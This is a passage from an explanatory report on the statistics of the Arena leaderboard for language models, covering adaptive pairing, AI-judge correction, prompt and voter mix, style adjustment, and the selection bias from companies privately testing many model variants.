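They simulated four adaptive rules, each of which drew 10% of its pairs at random. The greedy rule otherwise drew pairs from the five models that were leading at the time. The uncertainty rule favoured models with close scores. The third was the rule that LMSYS described in 2024, and the fourth, based on Arena's 2025 reply, gave models in the top 30% three times the popularity of the rest. Each simulated leaderboard had 10,000 votes, and a 90% interval for the gap between any two models should have contained the true gap in 90% of the runs. For the gap with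 the worst result, the rates were:

| Pairing rule | Plain fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% |
| Uncertainty | 50% | 87% |
| LMSYS 2024 | 88% | 88% |
| Based on Arena 2025 | 72% | 88% |

The plain fit did well only under the 2024 rule, which spreads the battles almost evenly. Under the other rules, its intervals could miss because the fit converges to different scores or because the pairing depended on earlier votes. The weighted fit handled both problems, and its coverage was close to 90% under every rule.

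Adaptive pairing is still useful when it is designed to answer a specific question. In another test, Sargent and colleagues counted how often 10,000 votes were enough to establish which of the ten models was best. Equal pairing with a weighted fit succeeded in 38% of runs, compared with 52% for a rule that concentrated on models still in contention for first place.

### Adding an AI judge to the votes

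Reweighting produces wide intervals, which are a practical concern. According to Sargent and colleagues, the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 could have held any rank from 1 to 29. Their method, PP-Rank, narrows the intervals by adding predictions from an AI judge, which can compare answers to many prompts that no human has voted on.

The judge may be biased, so PP-Rank uses human votes to correct it. Suppose the judge prefers A to B on 70% of a large set of prompts without human votes. On the prompts with votes, the judge prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer A 59% of the time. The judge therefore overrates A by nine percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 9, or 61%. PP-Rank applies the same correction inside the Bradley-Terry fit and weights each human vote by 1/P as before.

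A tuning number, λ, controls how much the method relies on the judge. The estimate is 59% at λ = 0, which uses human votes alone, 60% at λ = ½, and the 61% above at λ = 1. The method sets λ from the data to minimize the variance, so in large samples a poor judge does not reduce overall precision. In the test of finding the best model, PP-Rank raised the success rate from 52% to 74% with the same pairing rule. Without any human correction, the judge's intervals for at least one pair of models never contained the true gap.

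### Why some random pairing has to continue

Sargent and colleagues prove that a platform can't stop showing expensive or unpopular pairs altogether without losing precision, even if a judge can fill in for missing votes. Their method requires that every pair keep at least a fixed minimum probability of selection and that the pairing rule stabilize over time. LMSYS had stated similar conditions in 2024 for its own win-rate estimates.

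For example, suppose a pair's chance of selection at battle number t is one in t, so that it falls towards zero. After a million battles, the pair has only about 14 votes, and its win rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If the chance had stayed at 1%, the pair would have about 10,000 votes and a standard error of half a point. A judge that could predict every vote would solve the problem, but none can, because human votes are partly random.

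On a large leaderboard, each pair of models gets few votes from random battles, even when those battles are a large share of the total. If a tenth of Arena's 9.2 million votes had come from pairs drawn at random from the 90,951 possible on its text table, each pair would have received about ten of those votes. This is another reason to concentrate random pairing on a smaller group of models, such as the current leaders, when the main question is how they rank.

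A good judge can reduce the amount of random pairing, though. Sargent and colleagues tested this on four simulated models with prices taken from real ones: $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. The platform preferred to show the two cheapest models and drew other pairs only as often as the estimates required. The saving, compared with using human votes alone at about the same precision, depended heavily on the judge:

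| Correlation between the judge's predictions and the true preferences | Cost saving |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

A real platform would probably save less than the larger figures suggest. A randomly drawn pair cost about $21.60 per million tokens on average and the cheapest pair cost $0.23, so showing the $40 model less often accounts for nearly all of the saving. A platform whose models have similar prices would save much less. The steep drop between the second and third rows also means an operator should measure how well its judge predicts human votes before cutting back on random pairing.

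## Checking which prompts and voters the score averages over

Suppose model A beats model B on 54% of English prompts and 44% of prompts in other languages. If 80% of prompts are in English, A wins 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 44%, or 52%, and leads by 14 points on the Arena scale. If half the prompts are in English, A wins 49% and trails by seven points. B takes the lead when the English share drops below 60%, even though the models' answers and how much users like them haven't changed.

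A platform's prompt mix is the share of its prompts in each language, task type and difficulty level. Arena's mix has shifted by about this much. Singh and colleagues' plot of its prompt languages shows English falling from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Their text implies a smaller fall, from 76% to 57%, which would still put B ahead. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, around the time the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

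Giving every pair of models equal weight leaves the mix of prompts within each pair unchanged, so it doesn't fix this. An operator can correct the mix by weighting each vote by its group's target share divided by its actual share. If English votes make up 80% of the record and the target is 50%, each English vote gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each other vote gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A's win rate is then 49%. Someone has to choose the target, though. Arena's visitors, all internet users and one company's customers each use a different mix of languages, and each mix could produce a different winner.

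### The case for several rankings

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that languages differ too much for one ranking to serve everyone. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties that Arena collected between April and July 2025 and then released. The votes compare 52 models on prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings for each language, language family and type of task, and for combinations of these, leaving out any group with fewer than 50 votes.

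Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because another user voted the opposite way on the same pair. The global ranking gave the winning model at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of the votes. Each of its top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok-4, third overall, came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Scores were also much further apart in single-language rankings than in the global one, which the researchers take as a sign that people who share a language agree with each other.

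Their remedy is a small set of rankings, which they call a portfolio. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning. At the 65% threshold they highlight, five rankings together covered 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. They built shortlists of models similarly. With a stricter threshold, six models covered 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the selection method, compared with 21% for the top six of the global ranking.

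### Why the evidence is weaker than it looks

Votes also cancel when two models are close in strength. If A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, the 36 votes for B offset 36 of the votes for A, so 72 of the 100 cancel. A 64% win rate is a lead of about 100 points, which is ordinary on a leaderboard. The cancellation figure would be 72% whether A won 64% in every language or won 90% in half the votes and 38% in the other half. Groups disagree only in the second case, so the figure alone doesn't show whether they do.

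Small samples could explain the wide gaps in the language rankings too. According to Singh and colleagues, a score based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points. In a group of 50 votes on 52 models, each model appears in about two battles, so the standard error is roughly 250 points, and a model that wins both has no finite score. Coin tosses would therefore produce enormous gaps in a group this small. Moondra and colleagues found narrower gaps in random groups of votes, but that comparison is convincing only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

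The evidence behind a ranking can be thin. In Italian creative writing, for example, one model beat a second and a third beat a fourth, but there were no battles between the first pair and the second. The fit still ranked all four. Grok-4 may have come last for a similar reason. It was released on 9 July, near the end of the three months, so it can't have had many battles in Arabic or Hausa.

Coverage is an even weaker test of agreement, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the rankings predicts it. For example, one ranking could list the models in any order, with 108 points between neighbours, and a second could reverse that order. Whichever model wins a matchup, one of the two rankings gives it at least a 65% chance of winning. The two rankings would therefore cover 100% of the votes even if users voted at random.

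The rankings the method selected suggest that something like this happened. At the 65% threshold, they were Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge; none was English. At a 95% threshold, seven rankings still covered 95% of the votes, and one of them came from prompts in Latin. Votes in Latin are unlikely to reveal what other users want. Rankings from small groups have wide gaps, which lets them cover more votes.

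The claim that the leading models are nearly indistinguishable also rests on a conversion error. Moondra and colleagues note that 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's site in May 2026, and conclude that the first would beat the fiftieth 53% of the time. The correct figure is 57%, because Arena's scale uses 10 where their conversion uses e. The same error turns a 400-point lead into a 73% win rate instead of 91%. Their own global ranking spans 277 points from first to last, so their conversion would allow no predicted win rate above 67%, yet they report that the ranking gave about a tenth of winners at least a 70% chance of winning.

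None of this shows that voters in different languages agree. Models differ in how well they handle each language, and a person choosing one for Korean customers should look at Korean votes. Moondra and colleagues tested their rankings on the same votes they used to fit them, which favours whichever ranking has the fewest votes to match. A fairer test would fit each language's ranking on half of its votes and predict the other half. If the language rankings still predict those votes better than the global one, the disagreement is real. Groups that truly disagree can shift the scores, and three such groups are enough to create Condorcet's cycle.

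### Retiring a model while the prompts change

A changing prompt mix is easier to handle if all the models stay on the platform, because they all face the new prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when one leaves. Four models competed in 2,000 battles, the first thousand mostly on one kind of task and the second thousand mostly on another. All four stayed to the end in one run, but model D retired halfway through the other. The retirement changed all four models' ranks.

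A simplified version with their win rates shows why. Suppose the first half uses only the first task and the second half only the second, ties count as half a win, and every pair has equal weight. The fit then ranks the models by their average win rate:

| Model | All four stay | D retires halfway | Second task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% (1st) | 54.2% (2nd) | 66.7% (1st) |
| B | 55.8% (2nd) | 67.5% (1st) | 40.0% (3rd) |
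| C | 41.7% (4th) | 51.7% (3rd) | 30.0% (4th) |
| D | 45.0% (3rd) | 26.7% (4th) | 63.3% (2nd) |

B beats D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D retires early, B's win rate against D stays at 90% because the two never meet on the second task. B therefore takes first place from A, although A still wins 52.5% of their battles with each other. Reweighting the pairs doesn't help, since every pair already counts equally.

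Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one, which is debatable. A user who arrives in the second half cares about the second task, where D is well ahead of B, yet neither run ranks D above B. Fitting only recent votes would serve this user better, but the confidence intervals would be wider. The simulation's win rates are also extreme, since few real models go from losing nine battles in ten to winning eight in ten when the task changes. Retiring one model should matter much less on a leaderboard of several hundred, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025.

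### Adding features to the Bradley-Terry formula

Votes also depend on things other than which model wrote the answer, such as how long the answer is. The usual way to separate these influences is to add a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γz)))

Here z measures some difference between the two sides of the battle, and γ is its fitted weight, which is the same for all models. The fit can separate γ from the strengths because z varies from battle to battle. If A beats B mostly when A's answer is longer, the fit attributes those wins to length and lowers A's estimated strength.

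In 2024 the site's operators added four such features for style: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* defines the length feature as

(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

so that the difference is relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the features to make their weights comparable. If that means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival's had an advantage of 0.249, or 43 points. That is enough to turn an even match into a 56% win rate. Lists, headers and bold text were worth between three and five points each.

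The adjustment dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. These models are long out of date, but the changes show how much the choice of formula can affect a ranking.

### When an adjustment removes something users value

The weight on a feature also reflects anything that tends to occur with it. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to have more lists. The weight on length can reflect quality in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. If users prefer model A to model B because A explains its steps, adjusting for length lowers A's score even though the explanations made its answers better.

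Whether that is a correction or an error depends on why people voted as they did, and we can't tell that from the votes alone. An operator could test this by padding some answers without adding information, showing the padded and original versions to randomly chosen users, and measuring how much the padding helps. Any gain from padding is bias, and the rest of the preference for long answers should stay in the score. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

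The effect of style also varies with the task and the user. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the same three months of Arena votes as Moondra and colleagues. When two AI graders judged both answers to a maths problem correct, users still picked a winner 56% of the time. An AI model labelled half of the winning answers concise and 48% elaborate, so users had no single preferred style. One γ for length averages over people who like short answers and people who like long ones. In August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default, because it had noticed style affects votes on search answers differently.

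Adjusting for a feature of the voting page is safer. Users favour the answer on the left in battles that Arena starts inside direct chats, but that position makes no difference to people who later adopt the model. The adjustment also changes little if the platform assigns sides at random. Suppose A would win 60% of its battles against B without this bias, and appearing on the left adds 50 points to a model's rating. A then wins about 67% of battles on the left and 53% on the right, for an average of 59.8%.

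Arena also adjusts these battles for models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, and this adjustment is harder to judge. Users may favor these models partly out of familiarity and partly because they chose that company's model to suit their needs. A model might also continue a conversation more smoothly when another model from the same company wrote the earlier replies. That would help people who already use the company's models, but not the newcomers comparing all the models, who are the leaderboard's intended audience. Without the adjustment, a company could also gain points just because many people use its models in direct chats. Arena is right to remove the advantage from the overall score, though the size of the effect would be worth publishing.

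Neither adjustment deals with the prompts. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes from March to May. A model that is good at code could gain because direct chats involve more coding, even if the votes are unbiased.

### Repeated prompts

Many users submit the same prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. About 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January, which also makes them useful to a developer who trains on them.

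The released votes that Jung and colleagues studied include more than 1,000 simple greetings and 205 versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which language models are known for getting wrong. Users picked a winner in 79% of the battles over greetings, although the answers often barely differed.

Each of these examples has only a small effect. The strawberry question accounts for 0.15% of the votes, so a model that won 90% of those battles and half of all others would gain less than half a point. Arbitrary votes on greetings mostly pull win rates towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models without changing their order. But the most popular prompts make up 20% of all prompts, so a model that does well on them could gain many points.

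Since July 2025 Arena has capped the number of votes it keeps on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It identifies repeated prompts with a hash, a short code computed from the text, so a reworded version of the same prompt can be missed. Whether a prompt should be capped also depends on what the ranking is for. If thousands of people ask for help with the same tax form, their votes reflect real demand, and a cap makes the ranking less representative. A riddle that people type only to test the model is a better target for the cap.

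### Rankings by category

A separate ranking for each kind of prompt avoids most of these choices, since readers can look up the category they need. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 mid-sized categories and found that about 30% of all prompts concerned programming and software development. They then computed the rank correlation between each category's ranking of the models and the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, so the overall ranking was a good guide there. It was 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for processing and analysing data.

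None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three of them were in the top five for data processing. The clearest single case was MiniMax-M1, which ranked 19th overall and first in maths, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Noise also lowers the correlation between category and overall rankings, because each category has fewer votes than the full dataset. But a topic as narrow as home maintenance is unlikely to have many more votes than data processing, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

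Category labels need checking too. Of the 8,035 prompts that Arena had tagged as maths, an AI model classified only 2,773 as problems with a definite answer. When only one of the two answers to such a problem was correct, users chose it 74% of the time. A high place in the maths ranking therefore partly reflects presentation. Category definitions also change. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that merely looked like code from its coding category and applied the new rule to old votes.

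Smaller categories have less precise scores. Arena's Expert category, introduced in November 2025 for the most demanding prompts, contains 5.5% of all prompts. A model with 10,000 votes overall has a standard error of about 3.5 points by the formula above. With 5.5% of those votes, its Expert score would have a standard error of about 15 points, more than the gap between first and fourth on the overall text table in November 2026.

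Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose categories, weight each one and see the resulting ranking. A tutoring company, for instance, could drop software prompts and double the weight on science. People who rely on the ranking can therefore choose the prompt mix themselves, but they can also easily keep adjusting the weights until a favourite model wins. A company should settle its weights before looking at the ranking.

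### Rankings for a single prompt

Categories treat all the prompts inside them alike. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, instead let each model's strength depend on measurable properties x of the prompt:

strength of model i = β₀ᵢ + x × βᵢ

Each model needs its own weight βᵢ on prompt length. Both models in a battle get the same prompt, so if all models shared one weight, the length term would cancel out of the difference between their strengths.

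Suppose A leads B by 30 points on very short prompts and loses 10 points of that lead for every 100 words. The two are level at 300 words, and B is ahead on anything longer. Avelar Menendez and colleagues found reversals like this among five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, when they fitted the formula to early Arena votes. They also calculated the range of ranks each model could hold at a given prompt length. The ranges were narrow for short prompts and widened with length, until several of the models could no longer be ranked against each other from the votes.

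The formula assumes that strength changes linearly with prompt length. Two lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so a predicted reversal means little unless it falls at a length with plenty of votes. The widening ranges are a reason not to read too much into predictions at other lengths.

### A recruited panel of voters

Reweighting the prompts can't make up for people who never visit the site. Arena's voters choose to take part, and the published votes don't identify them. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, built a ranking called HUMAINE with a panel it selected itself. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the results from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who compared 28 models. The panel covered 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants chose their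 own topics and had to exchange at least three messages with both models before voting.

The statistical model gives each AI model an overall strength plus an adjustment for each group. It pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the votes clearly support them, to guard against the inflated gaps that come from fitting small groups separately. It then averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the census population.

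The weights can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model wins 60% of battles among people under 35, 50% among those aged 35 to 54 and 45% among older people. If these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, the model wins 51% overall, a lead of 7 rating points. On a website where they make up 70%, 20% and 10% of voters, it wins 56.5%, a lead of 45 rating points.

Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The groups were of similar size, so noise should have affected all three averages about equally. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older.

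*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of models on marketing tasks, found only small differences in rank between age groups from 25 to 64. Its youngest and oldest groups showed larger shifts, but each had fewer than 200 votes, so the shifts could be noise. The paper therefore provides little evidence for or against the contrast between young and old that Petrova and colleagues found.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both on the panel and in the global ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted to Arena votes. Magistral Medium was close behind the panel's top two, but the same version came last of 52 in the ranking fitted to Arena votes. The two platforms had different voters and different conversations. Only 2.4% of the panel's conversations were requests for technical help, while health, sport and cooking were among the most common subjects. The platforms may also have run the model with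 different settings. It isn't possible to say how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

Prolific sells access to panels like this one, so it has an interest in showing that they matter. Its participants also signed up for paid studies, which most people never do, and a panel from two English-speaking countries can't answer any of the questions about language. Panels are also expensive. At £9 an hour and about 15 minutes per comparison, participants' pay for the roughly 24,000 comparisons came to about £54,000. At the same rate, buying as many votes as Arena's text table had in November 2026 would cost about £21 million.

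## Checking how the entrants were chosen

A company that tests many models on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score can gain an advantage that reweighting prompts or voters will not remove. The best-known case on Arena is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 one version ranked second, but the version Meta released for download ranked 32nd.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced its Llama 4 model with an Arena score of 1,417, which an "experimental chat version" had earned. That was slightly below the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena, labelled as optimised for conversation, was different from the one they could download.

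Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

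Arena also tested the public version, which stood 32nd on 12 April. The 30-place gap between the versions may amount to only a modest number of points, since The Decoder noted that many models had similar scores. Still, adjusting for style moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. If length and formatting had been its only advantages over the public version, it should have fallen much further. Voters probably also liked qualities that the adjustment didn't measure, such as the experimental version's tone.

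Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He had a motive to play down a ranking on which the released model had done badly, but his account fits the results.

### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of that April, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million battles with past copies of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 organisations. Arena's public records leave out private models, so the researchers also wrote a script that visited the site between January and March 2025. In most of the 5,864 battles it collected, the script asked the models who they were.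 Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the scores.

The script found ten private variants from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. It found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for models that can read images.

The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about their own identity. Four of Meta's 27 variants were identified from only one or two answers. Other companies also build on Meta's Llama models, and two of Nvidia's private variants gave their name as "Llama Nemotron", so the count for Meta could be too high. It could also be too low, because the researchers could not attribute 14 private models to anyone. Arena disputed several of the study's findings but not this count.

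Even if the count is exact, Meta may not have chosen the experimental Maverick from 27 versions of the same model, because Llama 4 came in several sizes and some of the variants may have been candidates for other releases. The variants' scores are also unknown, so the study couldn't measure how much higher the published version scored than the rest.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome. Cohere had entered several models on Arena, and the study began after its staff noticed that one of them, Aya Expanse, appeared in few battles. The Allen Institute for AI, where another of the researchers works, also had models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses Cohere's entries and credits Arena's organisers with building something valuable, but its language is sometimes heated. Its measurements deserve more weight than its judgement of the leading companies, whose behaviour it calls "a new low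 for the AI research field".

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a company tests two identical models, and each measured score has a standard error of σ. The two scores differ by 1.13σ on average. The higher score is half that distance above their average, so a company that publishes only that score gains an average of 0.56σ from luck.

There is no such simple formula for more than a few variants, but a computer can draw many sets of N random errors and average the largest error in each set. The table shows the results, along with the gain in points for two sizes of 95% interval. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

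| Identical variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Points, with intervals of ±20 | Points, with intervals of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 | 6 |

With 27 variants, the gain happens to match the interval's margin. Adding another 23 variants would increase the gain by only a quarter of a standard error. The number of votes affects the gain more. By the study's standard-error formula, an interval of ±20 takes about 1,200 votes per variant, and one of ±5 takes about 18,500. Even a five-point gain can matter among the leaders, which are often only a few points apart.

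The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this selection. A 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time. If a company tests 27 identical variants, the chance that none of their intervals lies entirely above the true score is 0.975^27, or about 50%. The interval around the highest score therefore contains the true score only about half the time.

### When the variants differ in strength

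A company has little reason to test identical models. Developers often finish training with several candidates that are strong in different areas, and they can use a clear lead on a public leaderboard to decide which one to release. The published score then rises partly because the company has found a stronger model.

The gain now depends on two spreads: the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and the standard error of the measurements. If both follow a normal distribution, then

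gain = e × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

where e is the number of standard errors in the table above. Take 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes on each, the standard error is about 6.3 points. The combined spread is √(400 + 40), or 21 points, so the best measured score should be about 42 points above the average.

Real strength and luck contribute to the gain in proportion to their variances, so real strength accounts for 400/440 of it, or 38 points, and luck for the other four. If the 27 variants had been identical, with the same number of votes, luck would have added almost 13 points. It adds less here because real differences in strength usually determine which variant comes first.

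Testing many variants can give a company an unfair advantage even when the differences between the variants are real. Suppose company A's variants average 1,190 points and company B's average 1,210, each with a standard deviation of 20. B releases one variant chosen at random. A tests ten and releases the strongest, which should score about 1,221 even if the votes contain no noise. A's released model really is stronger on Arena than B's, but B could have gained the same 31 points by testing ten variants. A reader who takes the ranking as evidence that A builds better models would be wrong.

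### The dispute over the size of the gain

Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, and the resulting gain became the most disputed number in their study. It is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and appendix. The larger figure looks like it was left over from an earlier draft. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects to a gain of 100 points from 20 variants.

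The smaller figure is the one to use, but later summaries omit it. The abstract Singh and colleagues published for the 2025 NeurIPS conference gives no simulated gain. Neither do the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues, which keep only the simulation of two companies with unequal access to testing.

Both figures depend mainly on how much the simulated variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a combined spread of 27 points, while a gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a combined spread of 65 points. Arena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread rather than measured it on the site.

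Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, set up using real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation, √(2 ln N), that is too high here. The exact calculation gives about 14 points. Both figures assume that every vote has a winner, whereas ties make the results less variable. If 31% of votes are ties, as in the early data that Xing analysed, the gain falls to about 12 points, so the two sides almost agree on how much luck adds.

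They disagree about the rest of the gain. In reply to Arena, the appendix argues that identical variants are unrealistic and estimates a gain of about 56 points when 50 variants have a true spread of 20. The exact calculation gives 47 points, of which 43 come from real differences between the variants and four from luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, while *Feedback on Figure 7* counts only the part due to luck, because helping developers find their best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

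Arena has the stronger argument about the word "bias", because a released model that really wins more battles should have a higher score. But that argument doesn't address the complaint about unequal access, or show whether winning more battles on Arena makes a model better for people who don't vote there.

### Two live tests

To check the effect on the real site, Cohere entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena they were the same. It also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in its internal tests.

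| Models entered | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different versions | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 38 | 9 |

Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with ordinary noise. The gap has a standard error of about 15 points, and a gap of at least 17 points would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the researchers were arguing that a company could publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one. A company gains more from this when the intervals are wide, because the scores vary more by chance.

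The different versions provide better evidence of a real difference. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but the 38-point gap is 2.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. With the noise subtracted, the gap suggests a true spread of roughly 24 points between variants, close to the 20 assumed in the appendix. But one pair is very little evidence, and Cohere chose versions that it expected to do well on different tests.

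### Who could test private variants

The study described private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site could handle. It said it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

The comparison with Cohere is less reassuring than it sounds, because several of those nine were part of the researchers' experiment. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested a private variant before then, and that they learned of the practice from conversations with Arena's organisers in late 2024. They also point to a week in November 2024 when Google took first place, lost it to OpenAI and regained it a day later with another model, and they suggest that Google must have been testing several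 models at once. That is plausible, but Google could also have released two models that week because both were ready.

An open policy doesn't give everyone the same advantage, because a university laboratory that can afford to train only one model gains nothing from permission to test 27.

### Gains that fresh votes do not remove

Arena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the selection bias "quickly goes to zero". New votes are independent of the luck that helped a variant win, and each one reduces the weight of the old votes.

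How quickly new votes shrink a lucky gain depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from before the release. Suppose a company picks the best of 27 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, for a lucky gain of almost 13 points. If Arena keeps those votes in the score, the gain falls to about six points after 3,000 new votes and to just over one point after 27,000. If Arena drops them, the expected gain is zero immediately, but the score has a wider interval until more votes arrive.

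New votes do not remove a gain that comes from suiting Arena's particular voters. Suppose the 27 variants in the earlier example differ independently in general quality, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and in special appeal to Arena's voters, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Together these produce the true spread of 20 points, since 12² + 16² = 20².

| Source of the gain | Variance | Gain at selection | Gain after unlimited fresh votes |
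|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | 144 | 14 points | 14 points |
| Special appeal to Arena's voters | 256 | 24 points | 24 points |
| Luck | 40 | 4 points | 0 |
| Total | 440 | 42 points | 38 points |

In this example, more than half of the published gain would be of no use to a customer whose users have different tastes. The first two rows both make the model win battles on Arena, so Arena's votes can't separate them, but votes from a second group that played no part in choosing the model could. If a company's chosen variant beats its other variants by 38 points on Arena but by only 14 with the second group, the 24-point difference is the special appeal.

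The Maverick case suggests that special appeal can be large. Arena argued that any substantial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, but Zuckerberg described his team's tuning as easy, and Meta did not release the tuned, experimental version for download. Arena's voters were not necessarily wrong to like that version, since it may have been better for people who want friendly, elaborate answers.

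### Training on Arena's prompts

Testing private variants also gives a company more data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt users send it, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only a fifth of the data from its battles. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Such differences, together with higher sampling rates, gave Google and OpenAI an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, respectively.

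Arena objected to the claim that open-source models had received under 9% of the data, and put the share for open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the definitions differ. Singh and colleagues used "open source" only for models with the most permissive licences, and separately reported 29.7% for models that people can download under more restrictive terms. Together, the two groups received 38.6% of the data, close to Arena's figure.

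To find out how much the data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested all three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

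| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

A win rate of 23.5% corresponds to a deficit of about 205 points on the Arena scale, and 49.9% to almost none. Most of the improvement came from the first 30%. The study reports the full increase as a relative gain of 112%, which is correct but makes it sound larger than it is. The same change reduced Llama's share of wins from 76.5% to 50.1%, a relative loss of 35%.

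Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's and Arena's rankings, but that figure describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. The AI judge might give more credit than human voters would to some habit the model learned from the Arena samples.

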